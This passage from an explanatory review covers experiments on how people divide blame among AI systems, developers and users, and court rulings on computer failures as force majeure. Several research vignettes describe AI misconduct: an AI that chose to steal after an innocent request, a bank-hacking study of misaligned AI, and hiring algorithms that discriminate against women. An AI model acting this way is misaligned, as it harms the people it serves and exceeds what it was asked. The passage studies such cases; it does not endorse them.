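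How much participants blamed the AI depended much more on the participant than on the story. Some wrote that software cannot be to blame, and they blamed the AI very little. Others wrote that the AI had made the decision, and they blamed it about as much as they blamed the companies. This second group was also slightly harsher on the developer than the first group was, which is the opposite of what we would expect if blaming the machine let its makers escape blame. Perhaps they saw the AI and its developer as one party, or perhaps they held the developer answerable for the AI as a manager is for an employee.

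Lima and colleagues also tried to make the AI seem more independent by telling some participants that it had learned from past cases without explicit rules from its developers. This barely changed how much control participants thought the developer had over the decision, and it did not change blame. Carro and Lagnado shifted blame a great deal, but they varied the AI's independence by changing who chose to commit a crime. Telling participants how a system learned is a much weaker manipulation, and it is closer to what a company would say in its own defence.

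### Two driving studies that seem to disagree

Studies of car crashes appear to conflict on whom people blame. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine et al., 2020) described cars in which a human and a machine share control. One drives, while the other watches and can step in. When the driver was on a safe course and the watcher swerved into a pedestrian, participants blamed the watcher, whether it was the human or the machine. When the driver was about to hit a pedestrian and the watcher did nothing, both had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points out of 100 in each of the first two studies.

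In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people overall blamed an automated car more than a human driver for the same mistakes. They gave 198 people in one study and 317 in another a series of short stories about crashes, with a human driver for some participants and an automated car for others. In the second study, the difference in blame was inconclusive for simple driving situations. Participants blamed the automated car more even though, on average, they thought it was more likely than the human to make a mistake.

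Differences in study design explain most of the conflict between the findings. Participants in the study by Franklin and colleagues judged one driver at a time, without comparing a machine with a human. Those in the study by Awad and Levine judged a human and a machine that had both failed in the same car. In Awad and Levine's data, a machine that drove alone and hit a pedestrian scored 75.6 on a combined measure of blame and causal responsibility. The machine's score fell to 59.5 when a human was supposed to be watching it, and to 48.5 when the human drove and the machine watched. People seem to judge a machine more harshly when it fails alone than when a careless human fails with it.

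Neither study separates blame for the machine from blame for the company that made it. Awad and Levine asked some participants about the car and others about the company that designed it, and combined the answers as "industry". Franklin and colleagues asked only about the driver. Some of the blame participants gave to an automated car may have been meant for its manufacturer, but these figures can't show how much.

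When a driver shares control of a car with an automated system, the driver may draw blame away from the manufacturer. Scholars call such a person a moral crumple zone, a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022) suggests that this is unfair because people are bad at watching a machine for long periods. Their minds wander, and when the automation suddenly fails, they may not have time to understand what is happening.

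### When blaming one party spares another

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, studied how people assign blame when a human and a machine act independently of each other. Their three studies, with 628 people, covered driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and did so equally for humans and machines. In the third study, the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, somewhat as if they had a fixed amount of blame to divide.

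The relation between an AI and its developer seems different. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) had people use an AI app to sort photographs of mushrooms into edible and inedible. The participants then imagined trusting the app about a mushroom and giving the mushroom to a friend, who fell ill. In the second of two studies, 501 people rated four parties from 1 to 7. They gave themselves 4.74, the AI 4.63, its developers 4.27 and the friend 3.70.

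Participants who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more (a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match). Blame for the AI had practically no correlation with self-blame (0.01), so a general tendency to judge everyone harshly can't explain the link. The link agrees with what Lima and colleagues found about people who accept blaming machines, and with the bank study, in which adding a developer lowered the user's blame but not the AI's. Blame seems to move between parties that people see as separate, such as a user and a company, while an AI and its maker tend to be blamed together.

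The mushroom study also contradicts the usual ranking, because the developers received less blame than the AI. Mara and colleagues think people put the most blame on those closest to the harmful event. The participants had just used the app, and the story gave them no information about who had built it or how well. A few treated the poisoning as an impersonal event. "No one is to blame. It is an accident," one wrote. But most gave at least some blame to most of the parties.

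### What separates the studies

The main experiments differ in whom participants could blame and in what the story told them about each party's conduct.

| Study | Parties that people could blame | Conduct described | Most blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and Lagnado, first study | User, AI | The AI chose to steal after an innocent request | AI |
| Carro and Lagnado, fourth study, AI chose the method | User, AI, developer | The same, plus poor testing and an absent user | Developer |
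| Lima and colleagues | AI, developer, deployer | A bad decision by the AI | Usually the deployer |
| Mara and colleagues | Self, AI, developers, friend | The user trusted the app's mistake | Self and AI, about equally |
| Awad and Levine, both drivers err | Human, car or its company | Both failed to save a pedestrian | Human |
| Franklin and colleagues | One driver, human or automated | The same mistake by either | Automated car |

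Whom participants blame depends heavily on which parties they are asked about. They can't blame a developer if no question mentions one, and a question that does mention one reminds them that the developer exists. Blame also depends on how each party's conduct is described. Participants reliably blame a party that has clearly done something wrong, and it matters less whether that party is a human or a machine.

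The kind of harm probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems* (Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding from César Hidalgo and colleagues' book *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021) that people judge machines more by the outcome and humans more by their intentions. The paper adds that people blame AI more for physical harm and humans more for unfair treatment. This fits the harsh judgments of automated cars and the sexist rejection that raised blame for everyone except the AI. But Carro and Lagnado cite two exceptions. In one study, people judged humans and AI about equally in health care. In another, they blamed a robot on a farm less than a human or a corporation that had made the same decision.

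How blame is measured also affects what one can conclude. These experiments gave each party its own scale, so participants could blame everybody fully. But participants in the Super Bowl experiment had to divide the blame for the torn costume, so blaming one party more meant blaming another less. Separate scales are better for finding out whether people overlook a company, while divided blame is closer to the problem of paying for the damage, because the shares must add up to the full amount.

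If the blame ratings in the fourth bank study were converted into shares of a total, the developer's 82, the AI's 68 and Brown's 36 would become about 44%, 37% and 19%. The developer would still have the largest share, but it would be less than half, and more than a third would fall on a machine that has no money. People asked to divide the blame themselves might answer differently, especially if they knew that the AI could not pay.

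### Blame without a list of suspects

Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues used Twitter posts about well-known incidents to study whom people hold responsible when no experimenter gives them a list of parties to consider. The incidents included fatal crashes of a self-driving Uber and a Tesla, Amazon's biased hiring algorithm and the algorithm that predicted British pupils' exam grades. For comparison, they also included scandals and road accidents that didn't involve AI. The researchers read 1,342 tweets and found 563 in which the writer blamed or praised somebody or something.

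The algorithm was the most common target of blame, named in 28% of the 563 tweets. Companies were blamed in 13%, governments in 12%, "the system" in a broad sense in 11%, developers in 8% and users in 6%. In the bank study, by contrast, participants gave the developer 82 out of 100. People who blame the developer when a researcher asks may not think of the developer on their own. Even so, most of the blame went to targets other than the algorithm, including some that the experiments never offered, such as governments, which people blamed for failing to regulate.

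The tweets are weaker evidence than they may appear. Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues chose famous incidents that each had their own facts. The tweets were also so short that it was sometimes unclear whom or what they blamed. Someone who complains about "the algorithm" may well mean the company that runs it. The sample also includes incidents without AI, so the percentages don't describe reactions to AI failures alone.

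These studies count against the strongest claim about impersonal language, that people stop holding companies responsible once they hear that the AI did it. Lima and colleagues' participants read about an AI's decision and blamed the companies more. The studies still leave room for a weaker claim. People may not think of a developer unless something reminds them of it, and they blame it most when they know what it did wrong. Machine-agent framing that leaves out the company could remove both the reminder and the information. Event framing could do the same, but none of these experiments tested an account such as "there was an outage".

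The size of these effects outside the laboratory is uncertain. Most participants came from the United States or Britain and answered online for small payments, and a broader sample can produce different results. Awad and Levine presented their shared-control crash as a realistic newspaper report and found that people blamed the human about 11 points more than the machine. When they repeated this study with 2,000 people chosen to represent the American population, the gap was under 3 points. People in 33 of 40 demographic groups still blamed the human more, but a difference that small might not matter much in practice.

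Stories written for experiments also give participants the established facts from the start. Awad and Levine describe the aftermath of the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in May 2016. Tesla wrote that "Neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white side of the tractor-trailer", so "the brake was not applied". Tesla mentioned the software and the driver, who died, but not its own role in designing the software. Press coverage concentrated on the driver, and a rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators later found no evidence of this. Participants in the bank study read about the theft and the developer's poor testing in the same few paragraphs, whereas newspaper readers in 2016 heard the rumour before the correction.

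## Does seeing a mind in the machine take blame off people?

Some of Lima and colleagues' participants wrote that software cannot be to blame, while others blamed the AI about as much as the companies. Psychologists often explain such differences by mind perception, the degree to which people think an entity has a mind. The worry is that if a machine seems to have a mind, it will take blame that belongs to the people behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that companies could, in the extreme, evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Experiments give this worry only limited support, and they also show that the people behind a system can benefit when it seems to have no mind.

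### Agency and experience

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, a five-year-old girl, two adults, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a frog, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, or one personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. Someone who chose the pain survey rated all 78 pairs on a five-point scale to show which character was more capable of feeling pain. Gray and colleagues analysed 2,399 completed surveys covering 18 capacities and 6 judgments.

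They then looked for capacities that rose and fell together across the characters. Two dimensions, experience and agency, captured nearly all the variation. Experience, the capacity to feel, includes hunger, fear, pain and joy. Agency, the capacity to plan and act, includes self-control, memory, thought and knowing right from wrong. God, for example, scored high on agency and low on experience.

*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) notes that respondents saw less agency in the robot Kismet than in a man or a young girl. Later research has found that people see moderate agency and little capacity for experience in AI systems, according to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025).

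One of the surveys asked which of two characters would deserve punishment more if both had caused a person's death. Across the characters, deserved punishment correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and weakly with experience (0.22). Reluctance to harm a character showed the opposite pattern (0.26 for agency and 0.85 for experience). Gray and colleagues relate these results to Aristotle's distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, to whom others can do right or wrong. The link between agency and blame also fits Weiner's theory, since an entity that can plan and restrain itself could have prevented the harm.

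The figure of 0.82 is limited evidence about AI because it comes from the average scores of 13 characters, only one of which was a machine. The relationship it measures may also be partly true by definition, because Gray and colleagues counted knowing right from wrong as part of agency. No survey included questions about the people who had built the robot, so the results can't show whether those people would escape blame.

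### Two routes out of blame

The people behind an AI system could benefit whether or not the machine seems to have a mind. If it does, people may treat the machine as a culprit and blame humans less (the culprit route). If it doesn't, the harm may seem to be nobody's wrongdoing. Because a thing without motives can't be malicious, people may be less angry about the harm and less inclined to hold the company responsible (the no-culprit route). Machine-agent framing should help a company through the culprit route, and event framing through the no-culprit route.

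Making a machine seem more human should reduce the blame on the company through the culprit route and increase it through the no-culprit route.

The culprit route and the no-culprit route could both still be real, because researchers have tested them with different comparisons. Studies of the culprit route usually compare a machine that seems to have a mind with one that doesn't, while studies of the no-culprit route compare a machine with a human employee. The employee comparison also bears on the culprit route. Most of these experiments find that people blame a company less when a machine does the harm than when an employee does. Since people see more mind in an employee than in any machine, this suggests that a mind in the wrongdoer isn't enough to shield a company.

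### The machine as culprit

In 2020, only seven of the more than 1,300 resident physicians waiting for COVID-19 vaccines at Stanford Medical Center got doses in the first allocation. The centre's leaders blamed "very complex algorithms", and some protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) uses the case to show how an algorithm can become a scapegoat.

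*Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) examined reactions to seven real events, including a beauty contest whose AI judge chose mostly light-skinned winners. The study varied whether the account of each event included the moral violation. Including it led participants to see more wrongdoing by the AI, but not by the organization, the programmer or the users. Participants who saw more mind in the AI also thought it had acted more wrongly and more intentionally. Explaining the algorithm to participants did not make the AI seem more mechanical and, if anything, slightly increased the mind they saw in it.

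This only partly fits the culprit route. Blame for the humans failed to rise rather than falling, and the study doesn't show that the AI's apparent mind was the reason. Many participants also doubted that anyone had done wrong, which fits the no-culprit route better. Only 43.5% of those who read about a violation were sure one had occurred.

*Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) varied the machine's abilities and asked 347 people about both the machine and the company using it. In the story, a robot named Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields. It uses a new fertilizer although it is aware of a 20% chance that this will pollute the groundwater. The simplest Jarvis had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more advanced version had these too and could work out what people were thinking. The most advanced version also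 had something like emotions.

Participants blamed the simplest Jarvis much less than the other two, and the emotions made no difference. They also thought the company had acted less wrongly and less recklessly when it used a more advanced robot. They seemed to blame the company less, too, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Kneer and Stuart suggest that people may transfer blame from the company to the robot. A simpler explanation may be that the company seemed less at fault because it had made a better choice. It is careless to let a robot with no concept of human health choose a fertilizer, and less careless to give the job to a better robot.

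Joo tested the transfer of blame more directly, in three studies based on real incidents. In the first, 180 people read stories such as one about Mia, a photo assistant that labels a man's African American friends as gorillas, and rated how much mind the AI had. In the second, 163 people read about an AI that favoured high-status people for vaccines or one that censored important news. Some read that the AI was Tay, a tall 30-year-old male who liked hiking, had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. In the third, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. For some, the AI was Tony, a guitar player who could "make intentional decisions". The story also described the roles of the programmer, the company and the team that managed the AI.

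| Joo's study | Source of differences in perceived mind | How participants assigned blame | AI's blame when it seemed to have more mind | Company's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Participants' own views | Shares adding up to 100% | Higher | Lower |
| Second | A human name and hobbies | A separate scale for each party | Higher | No significant change |
| Third | A human name, a hobby and decision-making | Shares adding up to 100% | Higher | Lower |

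Participants blamed the company less only when they had to divide a fixed total of blame, as in the Super Bowl experiment, so the drop may not mean they thought any better of the company. When they could rate each party freely, they blamed the AI more and the company no less. Blame for the humans tended to rise, although the change could have been due to chance. Joo acknowledges that the results depend on how one measures blame.

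Even when participants have to divide a fixed amount of blame, their answers can still show whose share falls, and here the company's did. Blame for programmers, governments and the management team did not change significantly in any of the studies. Joo suggests that programmers are too closely involved in an AI's abilities to claim that it acted independently, while companies are less transparent.

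But the evidence from the third study is weak. Joo used a one-sided test, which looks for a change in only one direction, and reported a p-value of 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A two-sided test would give about 0.09. Joo also hadn't predicted which party would receive less blame, and checking several parties makes it more likely that one of them will show a drop by chance. Throughout the research, the company still received more blame than the AI.

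### A harm without a culprit

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) provides the main evidence for the no-culprit route, in eight studies of hiring. In most of them, participants read about a technology company, AeonTech, that hires almost no women because its screener gives them lower ratings. Some participants read that the screener was a human-resources specialist, and others that it was an algorithm. In the second study, with 770 participants after exclusions, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when the screener was the specialist and 61 when it was the algorithm.

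Bigman and colleagues attribute this gap in outrage to perceived motive. Participants rated the algorithm as less prejudiced than the specialist (59 compared with 75 out of 100), and in a statistical analysis this difference accounted for the whole gap. A person who keeps giving women low ratings may well dislike women, but people are less ready to believe this of an algorithm. Still, the algorithm's rating was well above zero, so participants did not rule out that it was prejudiced.

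Another of the studies varied who had programmed the algorithm. When its makers had a reputation for treating women badly, participants were about as outraged as they were at a human (5.83 and 5.85 on a scale from 1 to 7). Outrage was lower when participants were told nothing about the makers (5.52), and lower still when the makers were known for treating women well (4.96). Bigman and colleagues note that participants may simply have disliked the sexist company. Still, the result suggests that an algorithm reduces outrage less when people know something bad about the humans who made it.

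People's milder reaction to algorithms doesn't seem to come from ignorance about AI. Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at a human and their outrage at an algorithm. Weiner's theory suggested that impersonal explanations would soothe experts less. However, these workers rated their own knowledge, and someone can know that an algorithm has no grudge against women without knowing whether its makers could have prevented the bias.

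People's own words suggest the same thing. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, found that participants often described an AI as programmed and therefore as not having intended the wrong. In the tweets that Franklin and colleagues studied, people talked more about capability and bad results when an incident involved AI, and more about bias, duty and intent when it involved only humans. The incidents differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

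People can be less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is behind it without being less outraged at the company. In their third study, Bigman and colleagues asked about the company twice. Before participants learned of any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company that screened applicants by algorithm (24) than at one that used a specialist (11). Afterwards the figures were 65 and 60, and the difference was not significant. The discrimination added less outrage when an algorithm did the screening, but the company was no better off because people had disliked its use of an algorithm from the start.

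The company did benefit from using an algorithm in two other studies. When participants judged two discriminating companies side by side, they were slightly less negative about the one that used an algorithm (54 compared with 60). The effect was larger in a study of legal liability, in which rejected women sued under the American Civil Rights Act. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the company's liability at 67 when a specialist had discriminated and at 49 when an algorithm had.

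The liability result may not hold for other legal claims or for female participants. The women were suing for intentional discrimination, which requires proof of prejudice, so participants who saw little prejudice in an algorithm may have been applying the rule correctly. They might have been less lenient about a claim that doesn't depend on intent, such as negligence. All 225 participants were men. In a separate British sample, men were clearly less outraged by an algorithm's sexism than by a person's, while the difference among women was smaller and not quite statistically significant.

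Companies can also benefit after errors that don't involve prejudice. Srinivasan and Abi found that consumers reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm had made a harmful error than when a person had. The research included 2,999 participants, according to *Sorry, Siri* from the McCombs School of Business. Srinivasan and Abi argue that people see less agency in an algorithm, hold it less responsible for the harm and therefore judge the brand less harshly. On this account, people blame the company less when they blame the machine less, which is the reverse of scapegoating, where blaming the machine takes blame off the company. Mara and colleagues similarly found that people who blamed the mushroom app less also tended to blame its developers less.

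Leniency towards machines could nevertheless make them attractive scapegoats. *When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?* (Shank, DeSanti and Maninger, 2019) found that people assigned less fault to AI systems than to humans for wrongs that came from a joint decision. A manager who blames the AI for a human failing could therefore make the wrong seem less serious.

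### Responsible, but only a tool

A study of car-warning systems fits neither route well, because participants held a machine responsible while agreeing that it was a tool. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) told 746 people about a driver whose AI assistant gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was active in some stories and inactive in others, and the car either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, from −100 to 100.

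After a crash, an active assistant scored 47 points higher for responsibility than an inactive one, and the driver scored 28 points lower when the assistant was active than when it was inactive. The driver still scored 68 points above the active assistant. When the car avoided a crash, an active assistant scored 137 points higher than an inactive one, so being active added far more credit for success than blame for failure. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated, although a voice might make a machine seem more human.

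Longin and colleagues then gave 194 other people the crash story with a warning device that did not use AI. Whether this device was active did not significantly affect how much responsibility participants assigned to it or to the driver. People seem to divide responsibility between the driver and a device once they hear that the device contains AI, even if they call it a tool. Perhaps the label makes participants think of some power of judgment that they don't have in mind when they answer a question about tools. They may also use "responsible" loosely, to mean that the assistant did part of the work.

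The contrast is less clear for the driver than for the device. In the second experiment, the driver's responsibility was still 17 points lower when the device was active, and the sample was only half the size of the group that read about a crash with the AI. The AI label may therefore explain only part of the 28-point fall. Participants rated only the driver and the device, so the study shows how an AI might protect its user from blame but didn't measure any effect on its manufacturer.

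### Testing the theory

Some of this research is correlational, so the direction of cause is uncertain. In Shank and DeSanti's study and in Joo's first study, participants who saw more mind in the AI blamed it more. They may have blamed it because it seemed to have a mind, or seen a mind in it because they wanted something to blame.

Changing how humanlike the AI is avoids this problem but brings others. A name, a dog and a favourite film give an AI a whole personality, not just more of an apparent mind. The increase in perceived mind is also small. In Joo's second study, it rose from 2.3 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, still below the midpoint. These experiments therefore can't show what would happen if people came to see an AI as something close to a person.

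Two sets of experiments with humanized algorithms test the routes against each other, and both provide evidence against the culprit route. Bigman and colleagues told some participants that AeonTech's algorithm was "just like a human being" with its own tastes, and told others that it was a tool for computing information. Participants saw more prejudice in the humanlike version (60 compared with 46), but both groups were equally outraged at the discrimination (52). Bigman and colleagues think the apparent prejudice made people angrier while the human qualities made them more trusting and forgiving, so the two effects cancelled out.

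Srinivasan and Abi found support for their prediction that giving an algorithm human features would weaken the brand's protection. If people strongly tended to shift blame to a machine that seems to have a mind, the humanlike algorithm should have drawn anger away from the brand. A company that wants to limit damage to its reputation therefore has more reason to present its system as a mindless program than as a colleague with a name.

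The link between seeing a mind in a machine and blaming it may be weaker than the earlier studies suggest. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the fault mock jurors assigned to an AI had almost no correlation with how much agency (0.12) or experience (0.11) they saw in AI. However, the jurors rated the AI systems they used in daily life, not the one in the story, and 66% of them gave the lowest possible score on both questions about experience.

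Most of the experiments are also older than today's chatbots. Joo collected data in January and February 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and the robot in Gray and colleagues' surveys communicated through facial expressions and babbling. Hundreds of millions of people have since talked to AI systems that answer fluently. If these systems seem to have more of a mind, the culprit route could have become stronger and the no-culprit route weaker.

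The mock jurors' low scores suggest that most people still don't think AI can feel. Their perception of its agency may have changed more, because current systems can carry out long tasks on their own. Even so, in the bank-hacking experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants who saw the AI as a main cause of the theft still held its careless developer responsible.

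Researchers have also begun to study whether the milder reaction to algorithms varies between people. In *Person-Thing Orientation and Brand-Crisis*, Malika and Maheswaran gave 470 people a press release about a car recall that attributed the defect to either a human engineer or an algorithm. They propose that the reaction depends on whether someone is more oriented towards people or things. If so, the average reaction could hide the fact that blaming an algorithm placates some customers but not others.

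## Can a software failure count as force majeure?

People may react more mildly to a failure that seems to be nobody's wrongdoing. In law, describing a failure this way can also release a company from a duty, because several rules excuse a party when an outside event prevented it from performing. American courts have accepted some computer failures as such events since the 1970s. But the party claiming the excuse normally has to prove it, including by showing what its own people did about the failure. A company that wants a court to treat a failure as an outside event must therefore give a fairly detailed account of its own decisions.

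### What the excuse requires

An act of God is a natural event, such as a flood or a hurricane, that reasonable care could not have prevented. Force majeure is wider and can include wars, strikes and other human events. In American and English law, it usually depends on a contract clause that lists the events that will excuse the parties, often with a general phrase about causes beyond their reasonable control. An American company without such a clause may still rely on the doctrine of impracticability, which excuses a party when an event makes performance unreasonably difficult or costly, provided both sides had assumed the event would not happen and the party did not cause it.

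The wording of force majeure clauses varies, but a party usually has to show that the event was beyond its control, that the event caused its failure to perform, and that it took reasonable care to avoid or limit the consequences. Some clauses also require that the event was unforeseeable. The first condition resembles controllability in Weiner's theory of blame. However, Weiner described how listeners decide for themselves whether a cause was controllable, whereas in law the party offering the excuse must prove that the event was beyond its control.

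A failure doesn't count as force majeure just because nobody intended it. In an essay on autonomous weapons, Albader (2023) recalls that French officers at firing practice on a warship in 1906 killed an American on a passing ship. In Heider's terms the death was impersonal, since nobody meant to cause it, but France still had to pay reparations because its officers had been negligent.

### The bank whose computer failed on its first day

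Some of the earliest American rulings on computer failure concern bad checks. When a bank receives a check drawn on a customer's account, it has until midnight on the next banking day to pay the check, return it or give notice that it won't pay. A bank that misses this deadline generally owes the full amount, even if the customer's account is empty. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have adopted, excuses a delay caused by "emergency conditions or other circumstances beyond the control of the bank", but only if the bank was as diligent as the circumstances required.

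The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this rule to a computer failure in *Port City State Bank v. American National Bank* (1973). American National, a bank in Lawton, Oklahoma, was replacing its bookkeeping machines with a rented computer. It ran the two systems side by side for about two weeks and removed the old machines over the last weekend of November 1969. At about ten o'clock on Monday morning, the first day the bank relied on the computer alone, it developed a "memory error" and stopped working.

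Two checks drawn on a coin shop's account passed through the bank that week. One was for $72,000 in figures but seventy-two dollars in words, and the other was for $120,377.20. The bank should have given notice for the first check by midnight on Monday but gave it on Wednesday. Notice for the second was due by midnight on Wednesday, and the bank gave it on Friday. Port City State Bank, which held the checks, sued for the money.

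The Tenth Circuit upheld the trial court's decision to excuse both delays. Under the rental agreement, only the computer firm could make repairs, and American National had called it quickly. The firm said the work would not take "too long", and there was evidence that such breakdowns were usually short, so the bank could reasonably wait during the working day. That evening, once it was clear the computer would not be ready, the bank used its backup agreement with another bank two and a half hours away. American National's staff began processing Monday's checks on an identical computer there at about 11.30 p.m. and worked through the night. They went home when they heard their own machine was running, but it soon failed again and did not work until it got a new memory module on Thursday.

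Port City argued that American National could have met the deadlines by other means, such as returning to manual bookkeeping or using a different backup computer at the leasing firm's regional headquarters. The court replied that the law did not require perfection and that it would not judge American National with "20-20 hindsight". There was no clear evidence that any alternative would have worked. American National also had to stay open and serve its other customers, and radical emergency measures might have delayed its return to normal.

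The court accepted that American National could not return to manual bookkeeping because the old machines were gone, but it did not ask whether the bank should have removed them before the computer had run alone for even a day. A stricter judge might have found that removing them was why a faulty memory part made the bank miss its deadline. The decision also rested partly on deference, since the Tenth Circuit would overturn the trial court's findings of fact only if they were clearly wrong. Still, the ruling establishes that a computer failure can qualify for the excuse, because the court rejected Port City's argument that in law it never could.

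### Banks that could not prove diligence

In *Sun River Cattle Co. v. Miners Bank* (1974), the Montana Supreme Court reached the opposite result. Miners Bank, in Butte, sent its checks every evening by armoured car to a computer centre in Great Falls. On 11 May 1970 the car broke down, and the next morning the computer malfunctioned. The checks came back at 2.30 p.m. instead of early in the morning. They included two that a slaughterhouse had given to cattle sellers and that its account could not cover. The bank still had more than nine hours to return those two, but returned them a day late.

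The court said a bank must show what caused the delay, that the cause was beyond the bank's control, and that the bank was as diligent as the circumstances required. A bank that fails to show all three is liable. Miners Bank had a cause for at least part of the delay, but its witness, a vice-president, could describe only what the staff did on a normal day, not what they had done on 12 May. The court also expected more diligence from Miners than from an ordinary bank because Miners had lent heavily to the slaughterhouse and knew the state of its account. It held Miners liable for both checks, which came to almost $24,000.

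In *Nc Nat. Bank v. Sc Nat. Bank* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina rejected a bank's attempt to blame a computer breakdown for its late return of a $160,000 check. A power failure had stopped South Carolina National Bank's computer one evening, and the bank sent other banks a notice attributing a 24-hour delay to "circumstances beyond our control". But the computer was running again by six the next morning, before the check arrived, and the bank missed its deadline by four banking days. Its staff had decided to pay the check, and a clerk noticed only a week later that it lacked an endorsement. The bank lost mainly because it had already completed the payment, but the court added that even a 24-hour delay caused by the computer could not justify a four-day one.

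The Wyoming Supreme Court's *First Wyo. Bank v. Cabinet Craft Distrib* (1981) concerned checks delayed in transit, not a computer failure. After a courier delivered the day's checks from the First Wyoming Bank in Sheridan to its computer centre in Billings, Montana, a flood closed the road between them. The courier could have returned by another route, but the computer centre gave the checks to an airline instead. The plane arrived the next morning without them. They were found two days later at another bank in Casper, by which time First Wyoming had missed the deadline for a $10,000 check.

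The court found it "obvious" that the flood was beyond First Wyoming's control, but the bank still lost because it had no evidence that it had done anything when the parcel failed to arrive. The court contrasted this with American National's use of a backup computer. It also discussed a 1977 Kentucky case in which a bank had blamed a holiday backlog, an absent bookkeeper and two broken posting machines. A bookkeeper had found the bad checks before midnight but left them on the desk of an official who had gone home. The bank could have met its deadline by mailing them.

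In all the cases that the banks lost, an outside event or a breakdown, such as a computer failure, had actually occurred. The banks lost because the event did not account for the whole delay or because they could not show how they had responded to it.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extension of time limits* (1994), the current federal rule for checks handled through the Federal Reserve, lists "interruption of communication or computer facilities" and "failure of equipment" as excuses for delay. The version that applied to American National in 1969 mentioned communication facilities but not computers. A computer failure can therefore count, but the bank must still act diligently, and it gets only as much extra time as it needs to finish the job. A bank that cannot say what it did after the failure is not excused.

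### Whose system failed?

The bank cases depended mainly on diligence, but the source of the failure matters more under European air passenger law. An airline that cancels a flight at short notice, or gets its passengers to their destination at least three hours late, owes each of them between €250 and €600. It does not have to pay this compensation if it proves that "extraordinary circumstances" caused the disruption and that it could not have prevented those circumstances by taking all reasonable measures.

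In *SATA International* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU restated its test for extraordinary circumstances. The event must not be inherent in the normal exercise of the airline's activity, and it must be beyond the airline's actual control. For the second condition, the court distinguishes events that originate inside the airline from those that originate outside it, such as natural events and the acts of other companies.

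Ordinary technical faults fail this test even when nobody could have predicted them. A legal commentary on Mondaq traces this rule to *Wallentin-Hermann v. Alitalia* (2008), where the court held that a technical problem is extraordinary only if it meets both conditions. In *van der Lans v. KLM* (2015), an aircraft's engine would not start in Quito because two components had failed, and a passenger reached Amsterdam 29 hours late. KLM argued that the parts were within their average lifespan and that it had inspected them. The court still refused to treat the fault as extraordinary, because aircraft are complex machines whose parts wear out, and an airline has to keep them working.

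The commentary objects that this makes airlines pay for faults they could not foresee or avoid, and argues that the legislators probably wanted something closer to ordinary force majeure. That criticism is reasonable if "control" means the power to prevent a particular fault, but the court seems to mean responsibility for the system in which the fault occurred. On that reading, the rule works rather like strict liability for an airline's own equipment. The airline may try to recover the money from the manufacturer, although the commentary notes that contracts often make this impractical.

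The result changes when someone other than the airline runs the system that failed. In the *SATA International* case, the refuelling system at Lisbon Airport broke down in May 2017 and disrupted flights across the airport. The court accepted that refuelling is part of an airline's normal activity, and said that a fault could be inherent in that activity if it happened while the airline's staff were helping to refuel one aircraft. But it found that a general failure of a system run by the airport is external and can excuse the airline. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took the same approach to a software failure when it excused British Airways, whose passengers reached Stuttgart nine hours late. Europakonsument's *Technical problems on airport* reports that all the computers at the counters of a New York terminal crashed, and that a strike at the company in charge kept them from working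 for more than 13 hours.

A fault in the airline's own aircraft can also count as external if it stems from a hidden design flaw. In March 2016 Finnair cancelled a flight from Helsinki to Bangkok because the fuel gauge failed in an aircraft that had been in service for only about five months. According to a law report published by Chambers, neither the manufacturer nor the safety authorities had known of the problem. The manufacturer later recognized that a design defect affected every aircraft of the type. In June 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that such a failure can be an extraordinary circumstance.

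When Finnair cancelled the flight, nobody could have known whether its passengers had a right to compensation, because that depended on what the manufacturer would later find and acknowledge. If an investigation had traced the same gauge failure to ordinary wear, Finnair would probably have had to pay. The manufacturer's explanation therefore affected how the law classified the failure for the airline.

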